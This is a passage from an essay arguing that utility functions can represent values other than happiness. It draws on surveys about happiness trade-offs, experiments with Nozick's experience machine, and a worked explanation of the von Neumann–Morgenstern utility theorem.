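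Weakness of will could explain some mismatches, such as when students stay up late although they would be happier going to bed. Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked many respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose. In 28 per cent of cases, this differed from the option they thought they would choose. Excluding those cases, or analysing the choices people wanted to make instead, did not change the main conclusions about what people value besides happiness.

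Respondents may also have wanted to look good. In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (2010), an earlier version of the study, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues concede that moral or social pressure can make choices differ from true preferences. But such pressure would rarely push people towards the higher salary. Respondents also did not always choose the dutiful option. In one scenario, a driver on the way to a concert sees a truck hit a parked car and leave. Twelve per cent of the Denver patients said they would drive on, although they thought they would be happier if they stopped and called the police. Seven per cent said they would stop, although they expected to be happier at the concert.

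A psychological hedonist might suggest that respondents were thinking of how they would feel when they made the choice, since guilt about breaking a promise could start long before any concert. Some of the Cornell students predicted their happiness in the few minutes after choosing, while others predicted it for life as a whole. In both groups, 22 per cent of predictions didn't match the choice. This doesn't quite rule out the hedonist's explanation, because different students answered the two versions, and each might have cared about some period in between.

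The psychologist Christopher Hsee explains such choices by what he calls "lay rationalism". He proposes that people wrongly neglect how they will feel and give too much weight to things that seem more rational, such as the size of a payment or anything they can measure in numbers. On this view, the woman who takes the $140,000 job is making a mistake, because she gives too much weight to the salary and too little to her own happiness.

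Hsee's explanation fits the results about money well. It accepts premise 2, because the woman chooses the job that she expects to make her less happy, but it challenges premise 3, because it treats her preference as irrational. Hsee can call her choice a mistake only by assuming that she ought to maximise her happiness. If she wants the money to support her parents, she may have weighed her feelings correctly and decided that something else matters more. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about mismatches between their answers, only 7 per cent said they had made a mistake, although 23 per cent thought they would regret such a choice. Many explained that they were trading their own happiness for that of family and friends, or short-lived happiness for long-term goals such as a successful career. Self-reports like these can't rule out a bias that people are unaware of, but the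 strongest of the other influences on choice was a sense of purpose, which is hard to put in numbers.

### Happiness or health

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) posed starker trade-offs in *Would you choose to be happy?* They asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between a life high in happiness but low in one of income, physical health, family, career success or education, and a life with the reverse. In an LSE Business Review post of the same title, Dolan gives the example of choosing between feeling satisfied with your life but not having enough money to get by, and having enough money to get by but not feeling satisfied.

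On average, people preferred happiness to everything except health. The British percentages choosing the happier life varied with the kind of well-being in the question:

- 71 to 82 per cent when the alternative was a career;
- 62 to 72 per cent for education;
- 59 to 69 per cent for family;
- 57 to 67 per cent for income;
- 29 to 43 per cent for health.

In four of the five comparisons, most respondents chose the happier life, but not all did. Even for a career, the least popular alternative, at least 18 per cent of British respondents gave up the happier life, and at least a third did so for income. These minorities matter as much to premise 2 as the majorities do.

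The preference for health is harder to interpret. Respondents might choose health partly because they find it hard to imagine being happy while ill. They might also expect a healthy life to last longer. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, tried to remove both reasons in a survey of about 4,000 people in the same two countries. They told everyone that both lives would be equally long and would stay the same over time. A random half also read that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives.

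This time, 50.4 per cent of British and 53.7 per cent of American respondents chose the life with higher well-being and poor health for themselves. The information about adaptation made Americans significantly more likely to choose it, but had no significant effect on what British respondents chose for themselves. Even among those who had read this information, 41 per cent of British and 38 per cent of American respondents would rather be in excellent health and not feel happy than feel happy in poor health.

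A few respondents may still have expected health to make them happy, despite the terms of the question, because those who thought health was more important for happiness were less likely to choose the happy life. People who rated their physical health as poor were about 34 percentage points more likely to choose happiness for themselves than people in excellent health, after allowing for other differences. Perhaps people in poor health had learned that illness did not stop them from being happy, or perhaps everyone was attached to the life they knew. If the reason was only familiarity, some people might choose differently after thinking about it more.

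### Where young doctors want to train

Respondents in these surveys did not have to live with their choices. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2013) examines a real decision with serious consequences, which is how American medical students rank hospital residency programmes. Most students spend three to seven years in a residency after medical school. They visit programmes, deliberate for months and submit a ranked list. An algorithm then matches students with programmes in a way that gives them little reason to misstate their preferences.

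The researchers surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools before they knew where they would go, typically 11 days after they submitted their lists. Each student rated her top four programmes from 1 to 100 for how happy she would be on a typical day, how satisfied she would be with life during the residency, and how high her life would stand on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. She also rated features such as location, prestige, stress and how desirable the programme would be for her partner, if she had one.

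Prestige had a strong effect on the students' rankings but none on the happiness they expected. Suppose a student gave two programmes the same ratings, except that one scored 20 points higher for prestige. The results imply that the student would rank the more prestigious one higher 62 per cent of the time, but would expect to be happier there only 50 per cent of the time. The students also gave more weight to location, career prospects and their partner's wishes, and less to their social life, when ranking programmes than when predicting their happiness.

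When students expected to be happier day to day at one programme than at another, they ranked it higher in 71 per cent of cases. The figure was 77 per cent for life satisfaction and 80 per cent for the ladder. The 2012 survey showed a similar pattern. In Denver, choices matched predicted life satisfaction 89 per cent of the time and predicted happiness 83 per cent of the time. People seem to choose more by how good they judge a life to be than by how they expect it to feel. That makes life satisfaction a better guide to preference utility but possibly a worse guide to happiness, since a person may judge her life a success because she is getting things she wants for reasons other than happiness.

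A hedonist could reply that a student might accept a few miserable years of residency at a famous hospital for the sake of a happier career. To account for this, the researchers had also asked each student to predict, for each of her top three programmes, her average happiness during her first ten years as a doctor, for the rest of her career and after retirement. Together with her prediction for the residency, these answers gave a rough version of the happiness curve that Edgeworth had imagined. The researchers then combined the four predictions, using the weights that best fitted the students' actual rankings.

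The combined score agreed with the rankings in only 69 per cent of pairs, no better than expected happiness during the residency alone. It also failed to reproduce the trade-offs the students had made between prestige, location and other features. The researchers used the same weights for everybody, and a hedonist could object that some students may care much more than others about the distant future. But hedonism does not obviously explain why a partner's wishes should matter so much. Among students in a relationship, how desirable a programme was for the partner agreed with the ranking in 77 per cent of pairs, slightly more often than the student's own expected day-to-day happiness did across the whole sample.

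The study has other weaknesses. Only about 18 per cent of the students contacted completed the survey, and they may not be typical. Seventeen per cent said their list did not reflect their true preferences, often because of their family or constraints on location, but the conclusions held when the researchers left these students out. The students also answered after making their decision, which probably made expected happiness look more important to their choices than it was. People like to think well of what they have chosen, so a student who had just put a hospital first may have convinced herself that she would be happy there.

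### Moving to unhappy cities

People in some American cities consistently report lower well-being than people in others. Glaeser, Gottlieb and Ziv found in *Unhappy Cities* (2016) that residents of declining cities appear less happy than other Americans, yet some people still move there. The newcomers appear to be as unhappy as longer-term residents, so the explanation can't simply be that unhappy people are stuck in places they would like to leave.

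If people cared only about happiness, they would presumably move to happier cities until rising rents and congestion cancelled the advantage. Glaeser and colleagues argue that people also want other things. In *The price is right* (2014), a Harvard article about the research, they say people are willing to give up happiness and life satisfaction "if the price is right", and note that residents of unhappier cities receive higher real wages. The declining cities seem to have been unhappy even when they were prosperous, and earlier generations may have made the same trade-off.

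Moving house is as real a decision as ranking hospitals, and far more people make it. But the evidence is less direct, because Glaeser and colleagues use where people live and how happy they say they are to infer that they gave up some happiness for other things. Some newcomers may have expected the higher wages to make them happier and been disappointed. Others may have been unhappy before they arrived, and might have been no happier anywhere else. To find out whether newcomers knowingly gave up happiness, researchers would have to ask them what they expected before they moved, as Benjamin and colleagues asked medical students before the students knew where they would train.

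## Do people care about differences they would never feel?

The medical students would all have noticed what they got in exchange for some happiness. A doctor at a famous hospital is reminded of its prestige every day, and someone who moves to an unhappy city for the wages sees them in her bank account. Someone who cares only about her own experiences, but not only about how pleasant they are, might make the same choices. To rule that out, researchers need a choice between two lives that feel the same to the person living them. People almost never face such a choice in ordinary life, because they have to know that two options differ in order to choose between them. Philosophers have therefore relied mostly on an imaginary machine that Robert Nozick introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* in 1974.

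### The machine and its rules

Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain so that she would think and feel she was writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. She would actually be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. He asked whether she should plug in for life, coming out every two years to choose her next experiences.

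Nozick tightened the rules in *The Examined Life* (1989), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes at length. The person no longer takes breaks from the machine. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and everybody else has the same offer, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others. Once inside, the person forgets that she chose to enter. He asks readers to compare the machine with an average life rather than one of torture, and to ignore any brief distress the decision would cause.

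Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. Geist (2024), in *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, picks out three reasons he gave: people want to do certain things and not just experience doing them, they want to be a certain kind of person, and they want contact with a deeper reality than anything humans could build.

Refusing under these rules would prove a good deal. Write *e* for everything a person experiences after the choice, and *e*₀ for what she would experience if she stayed outside. The machine can supply any experience, so it can also supply *e*₀. Now suppose that her utility depends only on her experience, through some function *f*. Then the best programme available must rank at least as high for her as staying outside:

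max *f*(*e*) ≥ *f*(*e*₀)

Someone whose *U* is a function of her experience alone might be indifferent between the machine and reality, but she could never strictly prefer reality. Even the ascetic has no reason to stay out, because he can order a life of moderate contentment. Uncertainty about real life is no reason to stay out either, because the 1989 machine has a random device that could draw from the same range of experiences with the same probabilities. So if someone accepts all the rules and still strictly prefers reality, her *U* must depend on something besides her experience.

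### What people want and what is good for them

That result is about what she wants, but philosophers have usually used the machine to argue that hedonism about well-being is false. Weijers, a philosopher who has run several experiments on the machine, listed 28 scholars who thought this argument succeeded.

Their conclusion needs an extra step, because the fact that most people value contact with reality does not prove that it is good for them. Most people also value wealth, but that does not prove that someone who doesn't care about money is making a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that contact with reality makes a life go better in itself. The argument fails if something else explains their refusal better.

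Critics have proposed other explanations: people don't believe the machine would work, feel responsible for others, are attached to the life they have, or don't want to lose the people they love. Any of these could undermine the claim about well-being, but some would not affect the claim about what people want, or would even support it.

### Who refuses, and why

Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 people for a study published in 2014, and only 16 per cent said they would plug in. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version in 2018, and 29 per cent accepted.

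Weijers judged that 34 per cent of those who refused the machine rejected some part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine might malfunction. He thought another 10 per cent had imagined things the scenario did not include, because they called the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's main reasons for rejecting it. A further 9 per cent said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which is a good reason for a hedonist to refuse.

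Someone who expects the machine to break down may be maximising her expected happiness by staying out, so we can't tell from her refusal whether she values reality. But disbelief can't explain every refusal. If these three groups don't overlap, removing them still leaves about 40 per cent of the original sample refusing for other reasons.

Philosophers are hardly better than lay people at following the scenario's rules. When Guido Löhr compared the two groups in 2018, he found failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the lay people who did. The philosophers also gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the scenario, though slightly less often. The philosopher Ben Bramble worried that erasing someone's memory might end her existence and put a new person in her place. If he is right, people who refuse are avoiding death rather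 than turning down happiness. The usual reply is that the scenario implies that the same person survives.

Other people refused because of their families. One of Weijers's participants wrote, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others", and one of Löhr's philosophers could not ignore her husband and son. Nozick had tried to exclude such reasons, and anyone studying well-being has to discount them, since a person can do her duty and be worse off for it. But they are still evidence of what people want, which is the kind of evidence required for the objection to utility functions. The philosopher refused because of what would happen to her real husband and son, even though she would never feel inside the machine that she had abandoned them. She could experience a contented husband and a thriving son there for the rest of her life.

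Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill instead of the machine, and the share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A pill is more familiar than a tank, and this one changed people's feelings but not their perception of the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the choice is now between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation, rather than between pleasure and reality. The increase may therefore mean that many people care about staying in touch with the world but would be glad to feel better while doing so. The 47 per cent who refused the pill seem to want something else, perhaps to be sad when something sad has happened.

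### Waking up inside the machine

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the choice, so that a person learns she has been in the experience machine all along and may leave. If people refuse to plug in because they value reality, they should want to leave.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tried this on students in 2010, with 24 for each version. In one version, the student's real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 87 per cent preferred to stay in the machine. In another, the student was really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, and only half chose to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13 per cent chose reality, without mentioning that this was the prison version.

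De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. On this view, people choose to stay where they think they already are, whether that is the real world or the machine. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends this explanation, adds risk aversion to it, and points to people who find meaning in online worlds such as Second Life.

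There is plenty of independent evidence for the bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. They could then swap it for the other at no cost, but only about 10 per cent did. Since the items were handed out at random, far more students should have wanted to swap. In a study of electricity customers, about 60 per cent of those with a reliable, expensive service preferred to keep it, and so did about 60 per cent of those with a cheaper, less reliable one. Only 6 per cent of either group wanted the other group's service.

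It is less clear that attachment to one's own life is irrational in the same way. Weijers illustrates irrational preference with a child's first pair of shoes, which are worth nothing to anybody else but bring a parent joy whenever she sees them. He says preferring them to something that would give her more joy would be irrational, other things being equal. But a parent who keeps the shoes because her daughter learned to walk in them doesn't think other things are equal, and calling her irrational assumes that the shoes matter only for the joy they bring.

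The Monaco result is awkward for hedonists too. Half the students chose the life they already had over a millionaire's. If they expected to enjoy Monaco more, they turned down the happier life, as people do when they refuse Nozick's machine. But they may have doubted that money would make them happier, or have been afraid of the unknown. Each group had only 24 students, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

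Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard replaced a bias towards reality with a bias towards the machine by making the machine the status quo, and that the gap between 87 and 50 per cent suggests people weigh both pleasure and reality. Someone can believe that reality matters for its own sake and still prefer a pleasant illusion to prison.

### Boris

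For his 2014 study, Weijers designed a scenario with no status quo to favor. A stranger called Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, switching regularly without noticing. He had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine and nearly all his least enjoyable ones outside it. He must choose the machine or reality for good, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers told participants to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, and to assume that the machine worked perfectly. He then asked which choice was best for Boris himself.

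Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's scenario. In slides for a workshop, Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks the difference of about 40 percentage points into steps:

- 16 points from rewriting Nozick's scenario to remove distractions, while people still chose for themselves;
- 12 points from choosing for a stranger instead;
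- 12 points from making the stranger someone who had already spent half his time in the machine.

Only the last step deals with the status quo directly, although choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to the lives they have. Status quo bias therefore accounts for between 12 and 24 points, an effect large enough to make the 84 per cent who refused Nozick's machine a poor measure of how many people value reality above a great deal of pleasure.

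The majority may still have valued reality. As Rowland points out, Boris would be far happier in the machine. Suppose his happiness comes to 100 units in the machine and 40 outside, and that someone thinks contact with reality is worth another 30. She will choose the machine for him, 100 against 70, even though contact with reality accounts for 30 of the 70. The other 45.5 per cent chose reality for Boris even though he would be much less happy there.

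Participants were also judging what was good for Boris, not saying what they wanted. Someone could believe that the machine was best for Boris and still refuse it for herself without contradiction, because she wants things besides her own good. Weijers's result is therefore more useful for defending hedonism about well-being than for defending psychological hedonism.

### Losing the people one loves

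In 2011, Basil Smith raised the possibility that attachment to the present may really be attachment to particular people. In surveys of students and others, he asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave for a reality that felt no better or worse. In one version, they would have to form new relationships outside. In another, the people they knew would be recreated for them and life would go on exactly as before.

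Weijers followed this up with two online surveys in the United States. In the first, 140 people considered a permanent place in a machine whose experiences were vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. Each machine held one person, who would meet no real people inside, only enhanced versions of her favourite people and some amazing new ones. Forty-two per cent said that accepting would be best for themselves. In the second survey, 101 people read the same text, with the addition that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again, in reality or in a machine. This time 68 per cent accepted.

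Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. If so, much of what people want from reality is the company of the people they love. He presents this as a complication for experiments on the status quo, but it hardly supports the view that people care only about experience. The machine offers what feels like improved versions of the same friends. A person who turns it down because those friends would not be the real ones cares about a difference she would never notice.

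A hedonist can instead attribute the 26-point rise to loneliness, since life outside is less pleasant once everybody has gone and the machine becomes more attractive by comparison. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep real life equally enjoyable after the friends had left. Neither loneliness nor friendship explains the 32 per cent who stayed outside in the second survey. They gave up a more enjoyable life without getting anyone's company in return, although some may have distrusted the machine. Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more likely to accept in the first survey, but he had tested many possible influences and had not yet corrected for the number of tests.

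### Two lives that feel the same

Nozick's scenario and Weijers's versions of it offer extra pleasure in the machine, so they test how much pleasure people would give up for reality. Making both lives feel the same is a simpler way to test whether reality matters to people at all. In 2006 the philosopher Roger Crisp described a pleasant, rich life in which someone writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and falls in love, then a life in a machine with exactly the same experiences. Shelly Kagan had used a similar pair in 1994. One businessman dies happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Another has identical experiences, but everyone around him is pretending for their own gain. Most people seem to judge the deceived man's life to be worse.

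Rowland tested the idea by changing the story of Boris. In the new version, Boris's best experiences had come equally from the machine and from reality, and he would be equally happy in either from then on. Both lives would be new to him. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life. Of the other eight, seven either said they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasurable.

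The survey gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good, which is what a convinced hedonist would say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this mistake as serious enough to undermine the result. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the boxes, and that only one of the 73 participants explained her choice by saying it made no difference. This is a fairly good reply, since participants had to give their reasons, though people often come up with reasons after they choose.

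A deeper difficulty is what Weijers has called the freebie problem. When both lives feel the same, reality costs nothing, so it makes sense to take it just in case it matters. Geist sets this out as a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that only experience has value in itself. Let *x* be the value of the experiences in either life, and let *y* be the value of living in reality if it has any. Then

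Expected value of the real life = *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

Expected value of the machine life = *x*

If someone is 99 per cent sure that only experience matters, and *y* is 10, the real life still has the higher expected value, by 0.1. So nearly everyone might choose the real life for Boris while being almost certain that hedonism about well-being is true.

This is a serious problem for Rowland's case against hedonism about well-being, but it does less damage to the claim about what people want. Anyone who would prefer the real life for herself, even slightly, gives different utilities to two lives that feel the same, so her *U* is not a function of *h*. But she may care only about her own good and prefer the real life as a hedge, because she isn't sure what her good consists of. If she became convinced that only experience was good for her, she would become indifferent. To show that she values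 reality in itself, researchers would have to test whether she would give something up for it.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer explain judgements about Crisp's pair differently. People may prefer the first life on moral grounds, because the real novelist and scientist contributes to the world and the person in the machine does not. If so, that is another reason to distrust the comparison as a guide to well-being. But it doesn't support hedonism about motivation, because people who prefer the first life for the sake of the novelist's readers care about something that makes no difference to how either life feels.

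### Books with forged notes

Nobody in these experiments had anything at stake, and Smith objected in 2011 that people imagining a fantastic scenario are not in the position of someone who really has to decide. Smith also objected that the samples, mostly students at English-speaking universities, did not represent humanity. Later research has widened the samples a little. Kelly Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being was plugged into a machine that gave constant pure pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent thought it a good future to aim for. But the question is partly moral, and some respondents may have found the prospect boring or disgusting.

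The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects both of Smith's complaints. It argues that researchers don't need a sample of all humanity to find out whether philosophers have relied on biased intuitions, and that people may judge value better when calmly filling in a questionnaire than when gripped by emotion. That is reasonable if the subject is well-being, but for a study of what people want, Smith is right to ask whether they would act on their answers.

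Economists can't easily offer people a real choice between outcomes they will never learn about, because anyone who chooses for herself knows what she has chosen. Suppose a taxpayer's money could go to a cause he likes or one he dislikes, and he will never find out which. If he made the choice himself, he would know where the money went. The company in the deal solves this problem by erasing the woman's memory. The economists Gonzalo Arrieta Zefferino and Lukas Bolte solved it by having one person choose for another.

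*Red or Blue Pill?* (2023) is a plan for an experiment, filed in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record that lets others check what researchers set out to do. Participants make choices for another participant, Alex, who will receive two popular books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Al Roth. One set has notes to Alex handwritten by Milgrom and Roth, and the other has fake notes. Participants know that Alex prefers the originals. But once he has the books, no one, including Alex, can tell which set he received, so he could not sell the originals for more.

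Alex also receives some money as a surprise bonus. Participants choose between the originals and the fakes, with sums from $1 to $50 added to the fakes. Someone who picks the originals when the fakes come with $5, but switches to the fakes at $7, is willing to take between $5 and $7 from Alex's bonus to get him the real notes. Participants make these choices once for the case where Alex will learn which set he got, and once for the case where he won't. Arrieta Zefferino and Bolte planned to recruit 1,500 people and to tell two-thirds of them how likely Alex thought it was that he had the originals.

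Comparing the two cases separates the value of the fact from the value of the belief. If a participant would take $10 from Alex to get him the originals whether or not he will find out, she treats his belief as irrelevant. If she would take $10 when he will find out and nothing when he won't, only his belief counts for her. If she would take $10 when he will find out and $4 when he won't, both the fact and his belief count.

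Participants differed a great deal. Arrieta Zefferino reports in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* that 42 per cent treated Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22 per cent treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29 per cent cared about both the facts and his beliefs. So about seven in ten gave some weight to a fact that Alex would never discover. The average participant also valued accurate beliefs.

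This design largely avoids the freebie problem. Alex will notice the money, so a participant who reduces Alex's bonus trades something Alex could enjoy for something he could never detect. A slight suspicion that authenticity might matter would justify giving up a few cents, but hardly $10.

It is harder to tell whose preference the choices reveal. Arrieta Zefferino and Bolte assume that people choose for others as they would for themselves, but Weijers found that 12 per cent of people switched from reality to the machine when choosing for a stranger. If the same happens with the books, participants would care even more about having the originals themselves. But they knew what Alex wanted, and some may have sent him the originals out of respect for his wishes, or because they disliked taking part in a deception, without having the same preference about their own books.

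For the same reasons, the percentages do not establish what is good for Alex. Arrieta Zefferino describes them as views about welfare, following the usual practice in economics of assuming that people choose what makes them better off. But a participant, even a hedonist about well-being, might think that Alex is no better off with the real notes and send them because he asked for them. If she gives up $10 of Alex's bonus to do so, she has still put a price on a fact that will never affect how he feels.

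## How can a utility function represent values that bring no happiness?

The participants who chose books for Alex gave up some of his money for a fact he would never discover, which put a price on that fact. Decision theorists measure a person's own values in a similar way, using risk instead of money. They ask what risks the person would take to get one outcome rather than another, and turn the answers into numbers. They don't have to ask about feelings. The standard reply to the objection is therefore that premise 1 is false, because a utility function can describe what someone values without measuring how happy anything makes them.

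In *Truth and Probability*, published in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey assumed that people act in whatever way they think most likely to get them what they want. He warned readers not to confuse this with the psychology of the Utilitarians, in which pleasure dominated. The things we want, he wrote, may be "our own or other people's pleasure, or anything else whatever".

### A father and four outcomes

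Suppose a father is about to lose all contact with his young daughter. For the rest of his life he will believe either that she is thriving or that she is suffering, and he will never find out whether he is right. His happiness depends entirely on what he believes.

| Outcome | The daughter | What the father believes | Happiness *h* | Utility *U* | 10*U* + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | thrives | she thrives | 9 | 1 | 15 |
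| A | thrives | she suffers | 1 | 0.8 | 13 |
| B | suffers | she thrives | 9 | 0.3 | 8 |
| D | suffers | she suffers | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Ramsey imagined having "the power of the Almighty" and offering a person options to find out how that person ranks whole courses of the world. Suppose a being with that power lets the father choose among these outcomes, and the father will forget afterwards that he chose. He ranks C first, then A, then B, and D last.

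A ranking alone gives little information about how much he prefers one outcome to another. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 would represent it, but so would 100, 99, 2 and 1. The statistician Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, credits the economist Vilfredo Pareto with the general point that if utility only has to rank outcomes, any increasing function of it will rank them the same way. To learn more, the being has to offer gambles.

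Let the father choose between A for certain and a gamble that gives him C with probability *p* and D otherwise. If *p* is 50 per cent, he takes A, because his daughter is then sure to thrive. If *p* is 95 per cent, he takes the gamble, accepting a small risk to her for a good chance of a life without torment. Suppose he is indifferent at 80 per cent. When the being offers him B instead of A, he is indifferent at 30 per cent. Setting *U*(C) = 1 and *U*(D) = 0 gives

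*U*(A) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

*U*(B) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

These numbers are invented. Another father might refuse to put his daughter at risk for his own peace of mind unless the chance of C reached 99 per cent, in which case his *U*(A) would be 0.99.

Indifference is harder to observe than preference. *Ethics out of Economics* (Broome, 1999) starts from a definition common in economics, on which a person prefers one thing to another if she would choose it over the other. But people also choose when they are indifferent, so a choice does not always reveal a preference. Savage suggested adding a small bonus to one of the options, which should settle the choice if the person is indifferent. He admitted that this test is partly circular, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus.

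### The axioms and the theorem

Two answers about gambles would be of little use if the father's other choices had no connection with them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives conditions under which they do. Write *L* ≽ *M* if he considers gamble *L* at least as good as gamble *M*, and *L* ~ *M* if he is indifferent. Write *pL* + (1 − *p*)*M* for a gamble that gives *L* with probability *p* and *M* otherwise. A certain outcome counts as a gamble too. In their usual modern form, the axioms are:

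1. Completeness: he can compare any two gambles, so *L* ≽ *M* or *M* ≽ *L*, or both.
2. Transitivity: if *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, then *L* ≽ *N*.
3. Continuity: if *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, there is some probability *p* for which *M* ~ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N*.
4. Independence: for any *N* and any *p* above zero, *L* ≽ *M* if and only if *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ≽ *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*.

Continuity guarantees that the father has a switching point, such as the 80 per cent for A. It excludes a father who prefers C to A but would not accept even a one-in-a-billion risk to his daughter to get C. Under independence, adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options leaves his preference unchanged. If he prefers A to B, he must also prefer a coin toss between A and D to one between B and D, because his choice makes no difference when the toss yields D.

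None of the axioms is about pleasure or self-interest. People sometimes violate them, but caring more about a daughter's welfare than one's own comfort does not violate any.

The theorem states that if someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function *U* such that

*L* ≽ *M* if and only if the expected utility of *L* is at least that of *M*

With a finite number of outcomes, the proof follows the steps the father has already taken. By continuity, each outcome is exactly as good for him as some chance of C with D as the alternative. Call this its matching chance. By independence, he doesn't mind if the being replaces each outcome in a gamble with its matching chance. So a gamble that gives outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and matching chances *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, is as good for him as a single gamble between C and D in which

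chance of C = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + …

Independence also implies that he prefers whichever gamble between C and D gives the better chance of C. The sum on the right is the expected utility of the original gamble, with the matching chances as utilities. So he always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

Now offer the father a coin toss between A and D, or B for certain:

| | Expected utility | Expected happiness |
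|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between A and D | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 |
| B for certain | 0.3 | 9 |

For him the coin toss is as good as a 40 per cent chance of C, while B is only as good as a 30 per cent chance, so he chooses the toss. It gives his daughter a 50 per cent chance of thriving, though he will believe she is suffering however the coin lands. Anyone who predicted his choice from his expected happiness would have been confident that he would take B.

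### Changing the scale

Utilities other than 1 for C and 0 for D would also fit the father's preferences. If we replace *U* with 10*U* + 5, as in the last column of the first table, the coin toss between A and D has an expected value of 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 5 = 9, against 8 for B, so the toss still ranks above B, as it does for him. Every other pair of gambles also keeps its ranking, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant does the same to each gamble's expected value.

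In fact, these are the only changes that work. Suppose another function *V* also represents his preferences by its expected value. Since he is indifferent between A and an 80 per cent chance of C, *V* has to satisfy

*V*(A) = 0.8 × *V*(C) + 0.2 × *V*(D) = *V*(D) + 0.8 × (*V*(C) − *V*(D))

The same reasoning applies to every other outcome, with that outcome's matching chance in place of 0.8. So *V* = *aU* + *b*, where *a* is *V*(C) − *V*(D) and *b* is *V*(D). Broome calls this an affine transform. The difference *a* must be positive because the father prefers C to D. Once somebody has picked numbers for C and D, the father's preferences determine all the others, much as the numbers picked for the freezing and boiling points of water determine the rest of a thermometer's scale.

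Changing the utility numbers can alter the father's choices even if the outcomes stay in the same order. The square root of *U* still ranks them C, A, B, D, but it gives A about 0.89 and B about 0.55. The coin toss between A and D then averages about 0.45, so a father who maximised this average would choose B.

On any acceptable scale, the step from D up to A is four times as large as the step from A up to C. Ratios between the utilities themselves are meaningless because they depend on the scale. A's utility is nearly three times B's on one scale and less than twice B's on the other. We also can't compare the father's utility with another person's by looking at the two numbers, because we could multiply all of either person's utilities by ten and still represent the same preferences.

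### Why happiness cannot produce these choices

The father's happiness is 9 in B and C and 1 in A and D. No utility function *f* that depends only on happiness can represent his preferences, because he prefers C to A, which requires *f*(9) > *f*(1), and A to B, which requires *f*(1) > *f*(9).

A hedonist cannot explain why the father takes the coin toss by saying he has an unusual attitude to risk, because the father's happiness will be 1 however the coin lands. If he chose the toss because he preferred a happiness of 1 to 9, he would also prefer D to C, which means he would rather have his daughter suffer and know about it than have her thrive and know about it.

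He still cares about his own happiness, but much less than he cares about his daughter. Believing that she is thriving adds 0.2 to his utility if she is thriving and 0.3 if she is suffering. Her actually thriving adds 0.7 if he believes she is thriving and 0.8 if he believes she is suffering.

The function can also represent his attitude to being deceived. A coin toss between C and D and one between A and B both give his daughter an even chance of thriving and give him an expected happiness of 5. He prefers the second toss, which has an expected utility of 0.55 against 0.5, perhaps because both of its outcomes have something good in them. But his belief about his daughter is certain to be false in the second toss and true in the first. A father who wanted to know the truth about her, even if it was terrible, might prefer the first. His preferences could also satisfy the axioms, with lower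 utilities for A and B.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Utility*, a chapter of his course text on decision theory, that a person has to weigh all her reasons against each other somehow, because she has to make a single choice. One could give her separate functions for moral and emotional utility, he says, but she can't choose one act on moral grounds and a different act on emotional ones. The same argument applies to a daughter's welfare, a father's comfort and the truth of a belief, though they may seem too different to combine in a single number. Schwarz accepts that the precision of such numbers is an idealisation.

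### What counts as an outcome

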